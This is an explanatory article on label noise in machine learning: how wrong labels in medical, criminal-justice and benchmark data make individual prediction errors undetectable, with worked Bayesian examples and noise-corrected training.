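# The "lottery of mistakes": why accurate models trained on noisy labels err unpredictably for individuals

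## What are noisy labels, and how common are they?

Label noise means wrong answers in the data that a machine-learning model learns from. It matters most where a model informs decisions about individual people. For example, suppose a woman in the twelfth week of pregnancy attends her first hospital appointment. A midwife enters her age, weight, blood pressure and family history into a model that predicts whether she will develop gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. The model learned from the records of earlier patients and is right for most of the women it assesses. It predicts that this woman will not develop the condition.

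However, the earlier records listed a few women with diabetes as healthy and a few healthy women as having diabetes. The hospital may know roughly how many records are wrong, but not which ones. Staff therefore cannot tell for which past patients the model failed, since a prediction that matches the record looks correct even when the record is wrong. The errors also affect the model itself. If the same number of errors had fallen on other women's records, training would have produced a slightly different model, which might have predicted diabetes for her. This is a separate problem, because whether a prediction would change under another plausible set of errors does not determine whether it is correct.

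The phrase "lottery of mistakes" comes from Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues' *Attributing Mistakes to Individuals under Label Noise*, a workshop paper at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Their full paper at ICLR 2025, *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, develops the idea in detail. They use the phrase mainly to mean that even someone who knows exactly how labels tend to go wrong can at best train a model that does well on average, without finding out where it fails.

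### Classifiers, labels and flips

A classifier is a rule that uses known facts about a case, called features, to sort it into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "will develop diabetes" and "will not". A case's label is the class recorded for it. To build a classifier, developers take a set of labeled cases, the training data, and use an algorithm to search a large family of possible rules for the one whose predictions disagree least with the labels. They then run the classifier on other labeled cases that they held back, the test data. The error rate is the share of cases on which the prediction and the label disagree.

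Both steps depend on the labels in the file. A classifier with a 5% error rate on test data gave a different answer from the label in about one case in twenty. This means it was wrong about one person in twenty only if the labels are correct.

The true label y is the correct answer for a case, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The noisy label ỹ is the recorded answer, which may be wrong. The flip u is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they agree. Any two of these determine the third, since ỹ = y + u − 2yu, which equals y when u = 0 and 1 − y when u = 1.

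A dataset of n cases has a list of n flips, which Nagaraj and colleagues call the noise draw. Suppose three patients have true labels 1, 0, 1 and a clerk records the last one incorrectly. The noise draw is (0, 0, 1) and the file shows 1, 0, 0. Someone who sees only the file cannot tell whether this happened or the true labels were 1, 0, 0 and the clerk made no mistake. All eight possible draws fit the file, each with its own set of true labels. Only one draw occurred, and it is fixed but unknown. Anyone who knew it could undo every flip and train on the true labels.

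For the condition in the opening example, one hospital could come close to counting its flips. Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning*, took 37,651 pregnancy records from the Coombe Hospital in Dublin, covering 2018 to 2022. In the routine record, staff mark gestational diabetes by picking an entry from a drop-down list. The diabetes team kept its own database, adding each patient once the laboratory had confirmed the diagnosis. Matching the two gave these counts:

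| | Routine record: diabetes | Routine record: none |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes team's database: diabetes | 3,388 | 564 |
| Diabetes team's database: none | 771 | 32,928 |

If we treat the team's database as the truth, 1,335 labels are flips, about 3.5% of the total. The error rate differs widely between groups. Of the women who had the condition, 14.3% have a routine record that doesn't list it. Of the women whose routine record lists the condition, 18.5% had no confirmed diagnosis, while 1.7% of those whose record doesn't list it had the condition. These last two figures are posterior noise rates, which measure how often a given recorded label is wrong. They are the useful rates for anyone who can see only the record.

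The reference database may also have gaps. In 2020, when the pandemic disrupted screening at the hospital, only 70% of recorded diagnoses had a match in the team's database, compared with 84% in the other years combined. Some apparent flips may therefore be women the database missed.

### Four forms of label noise

Researchers don't know which labels were actually flipped, so they use a noise model, which is an assumption about how likely each flip was. Nagaraj and colleagues describe four common noise models, which differ in what the probability of a flip may depend on. In the table, U is the random variable for whether a label is flipped, Y is the true label, G is the person's group, and X is the full set of features.

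| Form of noise | Chance of a flip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Pr(U = 1), the same for everyone | A rapid test that fails at a fixed rate |
| By class | Pr(U = 1 given Y) | A billing code that misses many true cases of a disease but seldom invents one |
| By group | Pr(U = 1 given Y and G) | A disease that doctors overlook more often in patients of one race |
| By individual case | Pr(U = 1 given Y and X) | A blurred or borderline picture, harder to label than a clear one |

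The billing-code example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Sepsis in silico*, a paper on detecting the condition from electronic records, notes that billing-code labels have high specificity and low sensitivity, meaning that patients without sepsis rarely receive the code, but many patients with sepsis lack it. Nearly all the doubt is therefore about patients labelled "no". In the Coombe records, too, errors were more likely for women who had the condition, with a 14.3% chance of a wrong label for women with diabetes and 2.3% for women without it.

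Label noise that varies from case to case is the most realistic form and the hardest to estimate. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, illustrate it by degrading clean pictures step by step. As they lower the contrast in a photograph of a dog, the fur and snout fade until the silhouette could be that of a black cat. As they add speckle to a handwritten 4, the open top closes and the digit turns into a plausible 9. Two pictures of the same class can therefore have quite different risks of being mislabeled. A uniform noise model needs one error rate, and a class-level model for a yes/no label needs two. A case-level model needs one for every possible case, which no dataset supplies without further assumptions.

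Occasionally, researchers can estimate noise rates from how the data were produced. Nagaraj and colleagues use laboratory experiments on stretches of DNA that regulate genes, where a positive label means that a statistical test found an effect. They treat each experiment's p-value as its chance of a false positive. This is a loose reading of a p-value, but it gives each case its own noise rate.

They also assume that the probability of a flip is always below one half. Without an assumption like this, a dataset full of wrong labels would look the same as one full of correct labels with "yes" and "no" swapped.

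### Recording errors, proxies and chance

A prediction can match the label but miss what people care about, or the reverse, and an incorrectly recorded label is only one reason. Three situations are often called noise, and they need different remedies.

The simplest kind of noisy label is a recording error, where the person or program making the entry gets a fact wrong. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces an X-ray report in which the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia. The program that turned such reports into labels missed the negation and labeled the X-ray as pneumonia, an error that anyone could correct by reading the report.

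A proxy label may be recorded accurately and still measure something other than the outcome that matters for the decision. Courts and prisons want to know who will commit another crime. As *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) points out, nobody observes offending directly, so developers train risk tools on rearrest, reconviction or a return to prison. When the label is rearrest, a person who reoffends and is never caught gets a 0, and an innocent person who is arrested gets a 1. One can write these as label flips, with reoffending as y and rearrest as ỹ, but correcting the arrest records will not remove them.

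Proxy errors also tend to follow a pattern. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of a heavily policed neighbourhood. Living there raises a person's chance of rearrest, and a model that learns this will wrongly rate residents as more likely to commit crime. The same article argues that COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, observe that researchers often assume a proxy differs from the truth by random error. When the error is not random, predicting the proxy well does not guarantee predicting the true outcome well.

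How bad the problem is depends on the crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that for violent offences, the racial make-up of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that in arrest data. This match is somewhat reassuring about groups but is little evidence about individuals, because two sets of totals can agree even when many of the people in them differ.

Returning to prison is also a proxy for reoffending. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Courts there can be so slow that a person finishes one sentence and then goes back to prison for a crime that predates it. Counting every return to prison as reoffending would mislabel that person. Singh and Castillo wrote the legal rules into a labelling program and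 revised it with specialists until it reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. This avoids misreading prison returns, but the labels still miss crimes that never reach a court.

When an outcome depends partly on chance, a model can err even if every label is correct. Suppose two men with identical features leave prison on the same day, only one reoffends, and both outcomes are recorded correctly. A classifier that uses only those features must give both men the same prediction, so it must be wrong about one of them. Singh and Castillo describe predictions about individual futures as inherently noisy in this sense. Better record-keeping can't prevent these errors; only more informative features could, and even they might not.

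Finally, some questions have no settled answer to check a label against. In *Imprecise Oracles Impose Limits to Predictability in Supervised Learning*, Sifar and Srivastava (2021) studied choices between risky prospects and found that people often chose differently when they faced the same problem again. The best models predicted people's choices better than the people's own earlier choices did. Nagaraj and colleagues list inherent ambiguity among the causes of label noise, but their definition of a flip requires a true label for comparison, so it fits a missed diagnosis far better than a question of taste.

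### How often labels are wrong

Labels are easiest to audit when a second person can check them by looking. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined the test data of ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They used a model to estimate the probability of each possible label for cases outside its training data, and flagged the cases where it gave a high probability to a label other than the recorded one. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged case, except in the two largest collections, where they checked a random sample. The team counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. About half of the flagged cases were errors.

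The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles. ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000. These figures are closer to lower bounds than to estimates, because nobody checked the cases that the model had not flagged. The checkers also made mistakes, and some corrections were wrong even though all five workers agreed on them.

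Audits since then have turned to the question sets that developers use to test language models, and the picture is much the same:

- *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of every question that at least one leading model got "wrong" in fifteen question sets. In four of them, including the school-mathematics set GSM8K, the share of mislabelled or badly written questions exceeded the error rate that the best models had reported.
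- Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They looked for items on which stronger models were *less* likely to match the official answer. Among the 200 most suspicious, leaving aside those with no clear answer, 95% had a wrong label. The judge was another language model, which weighed the opinions of several others.
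- *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-language model, describes the removal of 3,634 of 69,168 test items, or 5.3%, with a range from 0.6% to 18.2% across fifteen sets. Not all of these were label errors. In one set the official answer was at fault in 56% of the removals and in another in 32%; the rest had defects in the question or the answer options.

Land and Bikel also traced where the bad labels came from. The most common source was a mechanical rule that marked answers as correct if they satisfied it. Other bad labels were copied unchanged from an older benchmark or belonged to questions with no single best answer. Copied errors are not independent, because one mistake in a source can reappear in many later cases.

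Medical images are harder to label correctly because experts disagree about them. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviews 60 papers published between 2016 and 2023. Studies that measured how often experts disagree with one another, or with their own earlier readings, found rates between 5% and 40%, depending on the specialty and the dataset. If two doctors give different answers to a yes/no question that has a true answer, exactly one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. It can be higher because they may also make the same mistake.

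Labels that a program extracts from written reports are less accurate. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner re-read 50 films from each class of ChestXray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Under a lenient rule that accepted any plausible finding, 94% of the "hernia" labels counted as correct, compared with 76% for "normal", 60% for "pneumonia" and only 14% for "emphysema". Most of the films labelled "emphysema" showed air under the skin, a different condition from the lung disease that is also called emphysema. The error rate therefore varied by class, although these figures come from a single reader.

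Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists review 120 films from each of two other large collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. One radiologist agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%. For CheXpert, the figures were 49% and 50%. The sample held equal numbers of six classes, which overrepresents rare diseases with poor labels, so these figures don't estimate the overall error rate. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about one film in five, so by the argument above they were wrong on at least a tenth of the films, on average. The labelling program still seems to have caused most of the disagreement with the labels. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist disputed the labels of 70 films, and the original written report supported the radiologist's reading for 64 of them.

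*Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) compiled 280 studies that compared diagnosis codes in health records with a better source, most often a review of the patient's chart. In the middle half of the results, the codes identified between 44% and 91% of the patients who had the condition, and between 59% and 91% of the patients with a code had the condition. Between 90% and 99.6% of patients without the condition correctly had no code. The Coombe figures are therefore towards the good end. All but two of the studies came from high-income countries.

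Text labels made by fixed rules have similar problems. In *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, a physician checked 200 such labels about the order of events in hospital notes and rejected 40. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 15% to 26%.

Some labels are now written by language models. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can work out medical risk scores from a patient's notes. For its labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note and scripts computed the score. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the 1,047 test labels in the first release. They ran a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, five times on each case and accepted a verdict only when at least four runs agreed. They found that at least 27% of the labels were probably wrong or belonged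 to questions that could not be answered from the notes.

A language model used to check another may share its blind spots, so three physicians worked out 50 of the answers themselves. The original labels matched theirs in 20% of cases and the new ones in 74%. The team had picked these 50 from the cases where the two sets of labels differed most, so 20% is far too low an estimate for the whole benchmark. The comparison still favours the new labels, though about a quarter of them were wrong on these hardest cases.

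All these numbers come from rechecking labels, which isn't possible in criminal justice. An auditor can look at an X-ray again or open a patient's chart, but no file lists who really reoffended. Lending has a similar problem. A lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, and "default" usually means a payment overdue by a set number of days, which is a proxy for being unable or unwilling to pay. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* treats the amount of label bias as unknown and works out how large it would have to be to overturn a given finding about a risk tool's fairness. Readers can then judge whether that much bias is plausible.

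## Why can nobody tell which predictions are wrong?

Suppose a hospital has seen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain disease. It never records a healthy patient as ill, but it records 10% of ill patients as healthy. Its file then contains 90 positive labels, all correct, and 910 negative labels, 10 of which are wrong.

Staff who know these totals can be sure that the 90 patients with positive labels are ill. They know only that 10 of the other 910 are ill. There are roughly 10²³ ways to pick 10 records out of 910, and all are equally likely if the file holds nothing else that bears on the disease. The best guess for each of these patients is that the negative label is right, because it is right for 98.9% of them. Staff who guess this for all 910 will be wrong about 10 patients and unable to tell which ones.

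Nagaraj and colleagues use the same two rates in a short example about disease screening, where 10% of people are ill and 10% of those cases are missed. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* reports real miss rates from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses.

### The chance that a given label is wrong

This chance, the posterior noise rate q, follows from three numbers: the share of patients who are ill (π), the chance that an ill patient gets the wrong label (p₁), and the chance that a healthy patient does (p₀).

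A negative label can come about in two ways. Either the patient is ill and the label is wrong, which has probability πp₁, or the patient is healthy and the label is right, which has probability (1 − π)(1 − p₀). Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of both:

q(negative label) = πp₁ / [πp₁ + (1 − π)(1 − p₀)]

The same reasoning for a positive label gives:

q(positive label) = (1 − π)p₀ / [(1 − π)p₀ + π(1 − p₁)]

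In the example π = 0.1, p₁ = 0.1 and p₀ = 0. A negative label is therefore wrong with probability 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%, and a positive label with probability zero. (The version that Nagaraj and colleagues print has the noise rate of the wrong class in one term of the denominator. The slip hardly matters here, but with half the patients ill and 40% of them missed it would give 40% instead of the correct 28.6%.)

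Epidemiologists used the same formula during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Quantifying SARS‐CoV‐2 Infection Risk Within the Google/Apple Exposure Notification Framework* treats false positives as negligible and suggests a false-negative rate of about 30%. At those rates, someone with a 10% chance of infection before the test still has a 3.2% chance after a negative result. One hospital found a similar rate when it tested 501 patients on admission, about 10% of whom tested positive. *Estimating the predictive value of negative severe acute respiratory coronavirus virus 2* estimates that 97.2% of the negative swabs were correct and 2.8% were wrong.

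The share of negative labels that are wrong also depends on how common the condition is. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were ill and the hospital still missed 10% of them, 20 of the 820 negative labels would be wrong, or 2.4%. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* describes the same pattern for a drinking questionnaire. Among people who screen negative, 2% are at-risk drinkers if the population rate is 10%, and 4% if it is 20%.

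### Apparent mistakes, actual mistakes and regret

Suppose the hospital trains a model on this file and wants to know which of the 1,000 patients it gets wrong. Staff can compare each prediction with the recorded label. A mismatch is an apparent mistake, which Nagaraj and colleagues call an anticipated mistake. An actual mistake is a mismatch with the true label, which staff cannot see. Regret is 1 for a patient when the prediction looks right but is wrong, or looks wrong but is right, and 0 otherwise.

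The central result of the 2025 paper, its Proposition 3, is that the expected regret for a case equals its posterior noise rate. When staff score apparent mistakes against the recorded labels, the proof takes two lines:

1. If the label is right (u = 0), the recorded and true labels are the same, so the two verdicts agree and regret is 0.
2. If the label is wrong (u = 1), the recorded and true labels are opposites, so a yes/no prediction matches exactly one of them, the verdicts differ and regret is 1.

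Regret therefore equals the flip u, and its average, given the recorded label and the patient's features, is q, the probability of a flip. The second line holds only for yes/no labels, because with three or more classes a prediction can differ from both the true and the recorded label, and then a wrong label causes no regret.

If staff overrule a label and score the prediction against the opposite answer, regret arises exactly when the label was right, which has probability 1 − q. Overruling therefore lowers expected regret only where q is above one half. For any of the 910 patients with negative labels, it would raise expected regret from 1.1% to 98.9%.

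The proof does not depend on the model's predictions, so the result holds for any model, good or bad. Here are four models for the same 1,000 patients. The last one finds 80 of the 100 ill patients, including 8 of the 10 whom the hospital missed, and raises 45 false alarms.

| Model | Apparent mistakes | Actual mistakes | Looks right, is wrong | Looks wrong, is right | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
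| Predicts "healthy" for everyone | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reproduces every record | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gives the true answer for everyone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Finds 80 of the 100 ill, with 45 false alarms | 71 | 65 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The perfect model and the useless one have the same regret. Nagaraj and colleagues also found in their clinical experiments that models that shared a set of noisy labels had the same regret, even when noise-corrected training had made one of them more accurate. Regret therefore measures how far anyone can use the labels to check a model, not how good the model is. A larger dataset or a better algorithm will not lower regret. Nagaraj and colleagues name only two ways to avoid it: correcting labels and making fewer predictions.

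For the perfect model, all ten regrets are correct predictions that look like errors, even though the word "regret" suggests harm. Overreliance, where a wrong prediction looks right, is the more dangerous kind of regret. The table shows that the number of cases of overreliance can range from ten to none depending on the model, although the total number of regrets is fixed.

### Correcting the average without finding the cases

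None of this prevents a developer from learning how accurate a model is overall. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the two quantities different names: a model's risk is how often it disagrees with the truth, and its disagreement rate is how often it disagrees with the labels. Suppose each label has the same chance η of being wrong. The model disagrees with a label either when the model is wrong and the label right, or when the model is right and the label wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives:

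disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η) × risk

As long as η is below one half, a model with a lower risk also has a lower expected disagreement rate, so ranking models by their disagreement with noisy labels is still correct on average. The formula can also be used to calculate a model's true error rate from its disagreement rate. If 10% of labels are wrong and a model disagrees with 18% of all labels, its true error rate is 10%.

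The developer can't tell which predictions are wrong. In this example, an average of 18 out of every 100 predictions look wrong because they disagree with their labels, but only 9 of those are wrong. The other 9 are correct predictions with bad labels. Among the 82 that look right, one is wrong.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long faced the same problem, because they usually have to compare a new test with an imperfect older one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* lists three algebraic methods for correcting the estimate of the new test's average accuracy. These methods require known error rates for the older test and assume that the two tests err independently among people with the same true condition.

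Without such knowledge, we can't determine even the average. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which the US medical regulator wrote for companies that make tests, warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. When they disagree, the new test may be better or worse, and the guidance says there is "no statistical solution" to the question of which.

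The guidance also rejects the popular shortcut of rechecking only the cases where the two tests disagree. This misses the errors that both tests share. An unbiased estimate requires using the best available method to recheck some of the cases where the tests agree as well.

*A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* reports a small audit in which three epidemiologists did a blind re-reading of images that a model had searched for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. By majority vote, they sided with the model against the label on 6 of its 11 apparent false alarms and 3 of its 33 apparent misses, so nine predictions that looked wrong against the labels were probably right. They also re-read 20 images that both the model and the label had called negative, and the majority disagreed on 5. Checking only the images where the model and label disagreed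 would have missed those five. The epidemiologists are fallible too, since they were unanimous on only 69 of the 84 images.

### A 1% risk and a 40% risk

Nagaraj and colleagues use "susceptibility" to measure how many people are in the lottery. It is the share of cases whose posterior noise rate is above zero. In the running example, all 910 patients with negative labels qualify, so susceptibility is 91%, although only 1% of the labels are wrong.

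One objection to susceptibility as a measure is that it counts a tiny risk the same as a large one. If the hospital missed 1% of its ill patients, 901 people would be in the lottery, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrong label. If it missed 40%, there would be 940, each with a 4.3% chance. The risk per person would grow almost fortyfold, but susceptibility would rise only from 90% to 94%. If every label had the same chance of being wrong, however small, susceptibility would be 100%.

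The objection is sound. Susceptibility measures how many people could have received a wrong prediction, which is worth knowing, but it is a poor guide to how worried any of them should be. In the example, a negative result lowers a patient's chance of being ill from 10% to 1.1%. Nagaraj and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that such errors would undermine the value of screening because any patient with a negative result may have the disease. Whether 1.1% is acceptable depends on the disease and on what doctors would do about it.

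The posterior noise rate is the better measure, and it can use what the hospital knows about each patient if π in the formula is replaced with the chance of illness for someone with the patient's features. If the hospital misses 10% of ill patients whatever their features, a person with a 1% chance of illness and a negative label has a 0.1% chance of being a missed case. For a person with a negative label whose symptoms suggest a 90% chance of illness, the chance is 47%.

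Differences this large occur in practice. *Bridging the gaps in test interpretation of SARS-CoV-2 through Bayesian network modelling* estimates the chance that a negative Covid test was false for a person with a cold-like illness and no known exposure. The chance was 0.3% when 0.1% of people were infected and 14.6% when 5% were. If the same person had breathlessness instead of cold symptoms, the chance at the 5% infection rate was 76.5%, so the negative result was more likely to be wrong than right.

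So "nobody can tell" is too strong when the features are strong evidence of the true answer. A clear photograph of a dog labelled "cat" is almost certainly mislabelled, however rare such errors are. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find wrong labels in image collections. It starts from a neural network that has learned to reproduce nearly all its labels, including the wrong ones, much like the second model in the table. Comparing the network's predictions with the labels therefore finds at most 7% of the errors.

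Their method instead compares which parts of the network would change if it were trained further on a picture, first with the recorded label and then with the closest alternative. They flag the recorded label if the alternative makes the picture look more like a typical member of its class. This caught 31% to 72% of the wrong labels, and 94% to 98% of the flagged labels were wrong.

The undetected errors were mostly ones that people also find hard to spot. In a collection with 100 classes, Li and colleagues caught 54% of the wrong labels that named an unrelated kind of object and 28% of those that named a related kind. Many medical predictions resemble the hard cases. Nobody can tell for certain from a woman's age, weight and blood pressure at twelve weeks of pregnancy whether she will develop gestational diabetes, so a wrong entry in her record looks much like a right one.

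### New patients have no recorded label

Regret requires a recorded outcome to compare with the prediction, so it applies to people already in the dataset but not to a patient at her first appointment. She would want to know how likely the prediction is to be wrong for someone with her features. That likelihood, unlike regret, depends on the model.

Wrong labels affect her in two ways, and regret captures only part of one of them. They changed the model during training, so a different set of errors might have led to a different prediction for her. The proof above does not cover this effect because it takes the model's predictions as given. Nagaraj and colleagues propose a separate measure, ambiguity, to combine both sources of doubt. They estimate it by retraining the model on plausible corrected labels.

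Label noise also affects the evidence for trusting the model. Suppose the model predicted "healthy" for 300 earlier patients who resembled her, and the records agree in every case. The model then appears never to have failed for people like her. But if 1.1% of those negative labels are wrong, about three of the 300 were ill. The hospital can allow for this by quoting her a risk of about 1% instead of zero, but it can't identify the three patients to see whether she has something in common with them.

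### Would clean labels be any better?

Even a model trained on perfect labels makes mistakes, and nobody knows in advance which new patients it will misclassify. Nagaraj and colleagues write that a model with 99% accuracy can misclassify anyone because of label noise, but so can an equally accurate model trained on flawless data, unless its errors fall in a group its developers can recognise. For future patients, then, the "lottery" describes imperfect prediction in general.

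When labels are noisy, nobody can tell even in hindsight which predictions were wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues call the result "regret", a term from online learning, the study of decisions made one after another. Regret usually arises there because the learner cannot foresee what comes next, but noisy labels cause it because nobody can determine afterward which labels were correct. If the labels are correct, every apparent mistake is a real one, so staff can pull the records of the patients for whom the model failed, look for a pattern, and fix the model or warn its users.

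With noisy labels, the same exercise can mislead. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* describes a check on screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Experts re-examined a sample of images on which a model and the human labels disagreed. Of 880 images labeled positive that the model classified as negative, they judged 560 to be negative. Retraining the model to catch all 880 as missed cases would have taught it mostly errors. The negative labels in the sample were more reliable. Of 2,710 images labeled negative that the model classified as positive, the experts changed only 140.

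A model that contradicts a recorded diagnosis code may also be right. In *Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement*, physicians reviewed 64 patients for whom a model confidently contradicted the recorded code, and they sided with the model in 52 cases. The model was unusually confident in the cases reviewed, so this result is weak evidence about its less confident disagreements.

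Researchers can examine individual errors when they have checked labels. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* describes a language model that uses patients' notes to establish whether and when a cancer came back. It produced 134 apparent false positives. The researchers confirmed 38 as model errors and sent the other 96 to a radiologist, who reviewed the patients' scans. In 32 of those 96, the model's reasoning was correct and the apparent error came from limits of the study.

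The review also showed how the model fails. In two cases, it recorded a suspicious finding in a radiology report as a confirmed recurrence. In eight, it found a real event but gave it the date of an unrelated note, a specific fault that developers can try to correct.

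## Does training designed for noisy labels solve the problem?

Developers who know that some of their labels are wrong can allow for this in training. A good method can recover most of the accuracy lost to these errors. It cannot lower the number of regrets, which depends only on the labels, but it can change what kind they are.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose 100 patients have identical features and 70 of them have a disease. A model that uses only those features must make the same prediction for all of them. "Ill" is the better prediction, because it is wrong for 30 patients instead of 70. Now suppose the hospital records 40% of ill patients as healthy and never records a healthy patient as ill. On average, 42 patients are then labeled ill and 58 healthy. A model trained on these labels without correction will predict "healthy", since this disagrees with only 42 labels, and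 it will be wrong about all 70 ill patients.

More generally, a patient whose features imply a true risk r has a 0.6r chance of a positive label, and this exceeds one half only when r exceeds 0.83. Ignoring the noise therefore moves the model's cut-off for predicting "ill" from a true risk of 0.5 to one of 0.83. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), give the general formula, where p₁ is the chance that an ill patient gets the wrong label and p₀ the chance that a healthy one does:

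cut-off when ignoring the noise = (0.5 − p₀) / (1 − p₁ − p₀)

The cut-off is 0.63 for a hospital that misses 20% of ill patients and 0.53 for one that misses 5%. The Coombe Hospital's diabetes records have error rates of 14.3% and 2.3%, which put the cut-off at 0.57. If both kinds of error are equally likely, the cut-off stays at 0.5.

### The corrected loss

Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a measure of how wrong each prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Natarajan and colleagues replace it with a loss that developers can compute from the noisy label and that, on average, equals the loss computed from the true label. Nagaraj and colleagues call this noise-corrected training "hedging".

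For a given prediction, let a be the cost when the label is positive and b the cost when it is negative. An ill patient gets a negative label with probability p₁, and a healthy patient gets a positive one with probability p₀, so the two costs must satisfy two equations:

(1 − p₁)a + p₁b = true loss if the patient is ill

p₀a + (1 − p₀)b = true loss if the patient is healthy

Solving them gives:

a = [(1 − p₀) × (loss if ill) − p₁ × (loss if healthy)] / (1 − p₁ − p₀)

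b = [(1 − p₁) × (loss if healthy) − p₀ × (loss if ill)] / (1 − p₁ − p₀)

With 40% of ill patients missed and no false positives, the costs are:

| Prediction | Cost with a positive label | Cost with a negative label | Average cost if truly ill | Average cost if truly healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | −0.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy | 1.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns match the true loss. For example, when the model correctly predicts that a patient is ill, the corrected loss is −0.67 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, which averages to zero. As *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out, a corrected loss can be negative even if the original loss never is. Here, the negative loss for patients with positive labels offsets the loss of 1 for patients whose illness the model correctly predicts but the hospital missed.

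In the group of 100, predicting "ill" now gives a total loss of 42 × (−0.67) + 58 × 1 = 30, and predicting "healthy" gives 42 × 1.67 = 70. These totals equal the number of true errors each prediction would make, although nobody knows which labels are wrong. The trained model therefore predicts "ill", which has the lower loss.

Only the difference in loss between the two predictions affects this choice. That difference is 2.33 for a positive label and 1 for a negative label, a ratio of 7 to 3. Natarajan and colleagues prove that developers can get the same result by keeping the ordinary loss and weighting mistakes on positive labels by 0.7 and mistakes on negative labels by 0.3. If the model estimates the chance of a positive *label* well, developers can also get this result by predicting "ill" whenever that chance exceeds 0.3 instead of 0.5.

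The correction makes the losses vary more, so the part of Natarajan and colleagues' error bound that depends on the model's complexity is 2.33 times as large as without noise. For linear models, this part shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the same guarantee requires about 5.4 times as many cases.

The correction also requires knowing the noise rates. A hospital that assumed it missed 20% of ill patients when it really missed 40% would end up with a cut-off of 0.67, which is better than 0.83 but still too high. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates that gave the best accuracy on held-out noisy labels. This is risky when most errors are missed cases. In the group of 100, predicting "healthy" for everyone matches 58 labels and predicting "ill" matches 42, so choosing rates this way would favor no correction.

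Even with the right noise rates, correction does not identify which patients have wrong labels. The corrected model predicts "ill" for all 100 patients. Its predictions for the 58 with negative labels all look like mistakes, but 28 of those patients are ill, so the predictions for them are right. These 28 are regrets with or without correction, but correction changes them from cases of overreliance, where a wrong prediction looks right, to correct predictions that look wrong.

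### When ignoring the noise is enough

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) work out in *Label Noise* when developers can safely train on noisy labels as if they were clean. Given enough data and a suitable family of models, this is safe for every possible dataset only if the noise is symmetric, meaning that all wrong classes are equally likely and the true class is the most likely label. If the features determine the true class, the correct label only needs to be more likely than any single wrong one in every case.

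This explains why missed positives matter more in some tasks than in others. Suppose people label 40% of dog photographs as "not a dog". A clear photograph of a dog still has a 60% chance of the right label, so a model trained on enough such labels will call it a dog. But the features of the 100 patients leave room for doubt. Their true risk is 70%, so if 40% of the ill are missed, most of the 100 will be labelled negative. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can be relied on to do well on such cases without information beyond the noisy labels, such as the noise rates.

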